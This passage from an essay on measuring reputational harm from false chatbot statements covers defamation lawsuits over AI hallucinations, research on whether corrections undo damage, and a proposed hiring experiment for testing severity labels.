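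Lawsuits can't show how often false statements cause harm. According to a Mondaq article for lawyers, the usual suit is over invented crimes, professional misconduct or extremist ties. People seldom sue over a false claim about a bankruptcy or an affair that lost them one client, and someone who never learns why an interview fell through can't sue. Courts also don't hear about the many false accusations that no reader believed.

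An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the resulting sample could be. Suppose a chatbot makes 9,900 moderately damaging statements and 100 grave ones, and that 99 people lose their jobs because of the moderate statements and 30 because of the grave ones. If one in a hundred of the first group sues, and one in ten of the second, the courts will see about one moderate case and three grave ones. Judging by those cases, grave statements would seem to cause three-quarters of the job losses, although they caused fewer than a quarter.

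The evidence in a complaint is selective too. The Mondaq article advises claimants' lawyers to document lost business, withdrawn invitations and damaged relationships early, because courts want to know whether people saw a statement, believed it and acted on it. A complaint therefore won't usually mention the clients who stayed. Many cases also end before anyone tests the evidence. For example, Starbuck sued Meta over a similar statement about the Capitol riot, and the parties settled within months.

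A person may win a defamation claim without showing how much harm they suffered. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving life for murdering three women. He had actually served 17 months for a marijuana-related crime, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. A federal court in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. The amended complaint he filed in October has one count, defamation per se, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. If he wins on that count, he may never have to prove the losses that an evaluator would want to know about.

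### Whether a correction undoes the damage

A severity level is based on the assumption that people believe the statement, but not that they believe it permanently. If a correction completely restored someone's standing, a false accusation would matter mainly until it was corrected. Psychologists have tested whether corrections do this by telling people something bad about a person, retracting it and then asking what they think of that person.

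In *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020), Ullrich Ecker and Arina Rodricks found that retracted allegations did not continue to influence explicit impressions, meaning the opinions people give when asked. This encouraging result was somewhat surprising, because in other research people often keep using corrected information when they reason about events, such as the cause of a fire. It doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as unease that a reader wouldn't report or notice.

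In experiments reported in *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson found that negative claims about political candidates still lowered people's opinions of them after a correction, even when people saw the correction immediately and fully accepted it. She suggests that a negative claim may have a stronger emotional effect than its correction, or that people may reason that a candidate who has been falsely accused of one thing has probably done something else wrong.

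The difference between explicit and hidden impressions doesn't explain why these findings conflict, since Thorson's participants also gave their opinions openly. Politics may be part of the reason. Her second kind of effect was more likely when the false claim fit a participant's existing views, and an employer reading about Ilse Marrant would normally have no such views. But an employer with many applicants can reject one over a lingering doubt without having to justify it.

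In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates. Headlines phrased as questions about a candidate's link to wrongdoing could do nearly as much damage as headlines asserting the link, and even a denial could leave a worse impression than a neutral headline. If this holds for chatbots, "Marrant was not involved in the embezzlement" may hurt her when the reader had never heard of any embezzlement. Annotators may also be grading hedged accusations as less harmful than they are.

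Thorson, like Ecker and Rodricks, gave participants a correction after the false claim. Someone who reads about Marrant in a chat will probably never see one, and if Marrant objects, readers know she has a reason to deny the claim. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rate a false statement as less severe because someone could correct it.

### The subject, the audience or a lawyer

The people a text describes could also grade its errors. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources, and asked them to identify errors in the stories and rate their severity. They found mistakes in 61% of local news and feature stories. The more errors they found, and the more severe they considered them, the less credible they thought the newspaper was.

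The survey shows that many people will grade errors about themselves, and that they notice mistakes an outside checker could miss. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier reported that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors. A count of published corrections would therefore have missed nearly all of those stories, and evaluators who rely on complaints may miss errors in the same way.

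The survey is a limited model for grading reputational harm, though. Its ratings measure how serious a mistake was, and a distorted quotation or missing context can be serious without lowering anyone's standing. The sources also decided for themselves what counted as an error, so someone who objects to an accurate but unflattering story may call it severely wrong.

Marrant would know things no annotator could, such as whether her largest client is a church or whether she is about to apply for a licence. She would be a less reliable judge of how readers react. If a client quietly stops calling, she may not know why, and if she is badly upset, she may expect a disaster that never happens. Walters went to court over a statement that, by his own account, did him no damage.

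A lawyer can say what a sentence implies and whether it fits a category that courts recognise. But a lawyer's question is whether Marrant could win, and the *Walters* judgment shows how much that can depend on matters other than harm. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that suits of this kind would become pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers were enough to defeat them. Such a rule would change a lawyer's advice about a false embezzlement claim, but not what Marrant's clients would do if they believed the claim.

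Loss of standing happens in other people's minds, so the audience has the best claim to set the severity level. The person described should supply the circumstances that affect severity, and a lawyer can help write out implied meanings. People asked to predict the audience's reaction may overestimate how much others care, as Baker argued about defamation law, so it is better to observe what readers do.

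### The objection that labels ignore the reader

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* criticizes taxonomies for ignoring the reader. In the evidence it reviews, readers' reactions vary in ways a label would miss. People rely too much on confident errors and adjust their reliance when a model expresses uncertainty. Help from a language model makes them better at checking claims, but worse when the model is convincingly wrong.

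The scale consists of ten questions for users about how reliable a system's answers seemed. In a trial, 193 participants gave average scores, on a range from −1 to +1, of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the ability to verify sources and 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, and the scale's developers say it measures only perceived reliability.

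A user's reliability score is a poor replacement for severity levels because the person harmed by the statement isn't the one giving the score. If a chatbot convinces an employer that Marrant is a thief, the employer may give the chatbot a high score for reliability. A low score would be better for Marrant, since it would suggest that the employer had doubts.

Courts also disagree about how much checking to expect from readers. The Georgia court gave great weight to the warnings Riehl had seen. In a German case over AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishing companies to scams, Google argued that users could check the answers. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

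The objection is right about harm that has already happened. But before a release there are no readers to observe, and a developer still has to decide which errors to look for and fix first. Estimating how much damage a statement would do if people believed it helps with that decision. Waiting for evidence from real readers would let the person be harmed first, and reporting the error may not stop it from recurring. Keene alleges that false statements about him continued into late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them, and Grybniak makes a similar complaint.

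If two models have similar users, and those users believe minor and severe accusations equally often, accounting for readers multiplies both models' totals by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking may change if people doubt severe accusations more. With a severe weight of 24, model A's 18 minor and 2 severe errors came to 66, against 40 for model B. If readers believe severe accusations only a third as often as minor ones, the effective weight drops to 8, A's total falls to 34, and A looks better. If they believe them half as often, the effective weight is 12 and B stays ahead. Whether the objection matters in practice therefore depends partly on how often readers believe severe accusations compared with minor ones, which researchers could measure.

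### An experiment to test the labels

An experiment could test the levels by randomly assigning false claims to readers and recording what they do. The claims should be about invented people, so that nobody's reputation is at risk. Researchers would write plausible applications for accounting jobs and add one statement to each, either a harmless one, such as a graduation year, or an accusation that annotators had already graded.

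Suppose the researchers use 40 claims, ten at each severity level, and recruit people who hire accountants. Each participant reads ten job applications. Eight each contain one of the claims, and the other two contain only a neutral statement for comparison. The participant decides whether to interview each applicant and rates how much they would trust the applicant with a client's money. Because the researchers assign the claims to applications at random, differences in interview invitations should come from the claims.

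If employers invite 60% of the comparison applicants and a claim lowers that rate to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 readings of the claim to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Forty claims would take 15,400 readings from 1,925 participants. The analysis would have to account for how strict each participant is, since one person's ten decisions are related.

The levels would pass a first test if interview invitations fell further at each more serious level. Researchers should also check individual claims. If a false claim of an affair, graded serious, lowered invitations by 3 percentage points and a false claim of bankruptcy, graded moderate, lowered them by 30, the annotators would have misjudged at least how employers react. The levels also cover harm to housing and close relationships, and an affair that doesn't bother an employer might still end a friendship, so researchers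 would need to run similar studies with landlords and prospective friends.

To separate the terms in the formula, some participants could read that a background check had confirmed the claim, which comes close to the scheme's condition "if people believed it". Others could read the same claim in a chatbot's answer with the usual warning. If the confirmed version lowered invitations by 30 points and the chatbot version by 18, readers would be discounting the chatbot's claim by 40%. Comparing that discount between mild and grave claims would show whether readers' doubts could reverse a ranking of models. A third group could receive a correction before deciding, which would test Thorson's disagreement with Ecker and Rodricks in a setting closer to hiring.

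Participants could also predict what other employers would do. If they expected 70% to reject Marrant over a false claim of depression and only 40% did, the gap would measure the bias that Baker describes. Annotators who make similar predictions could then adjust their grades for that bias. The actual decisions are safer evidence than the predictions, though people may be more tolerant in an experiment than at work.

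The results would be less helpful for choosing weights. If employers invite 60% of the comparison applicants, no claim can lower the rate by more than 60 points. If a moderate claim lowers it by 10, the worst claim can be at most six times as bad on this measure. Six is below the break-even weight of 11, so model A would score better however harshly employers judged embezzlers. Researchers would need outcomes with a higher upper limit, such as how long someone stays out of work.

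Field experiments come closer to measuring those consequences. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), the sociologist Devah Pager sent young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee and had some of them report a fictitious drug conviction. Employers called back 34% of the white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. The employers had no reason to doubt the conviction, so this is good evidence of what a false one can do when people believe it. It also shows that the damage depends on who the person is, which a study using only one kind of applicant would miss.
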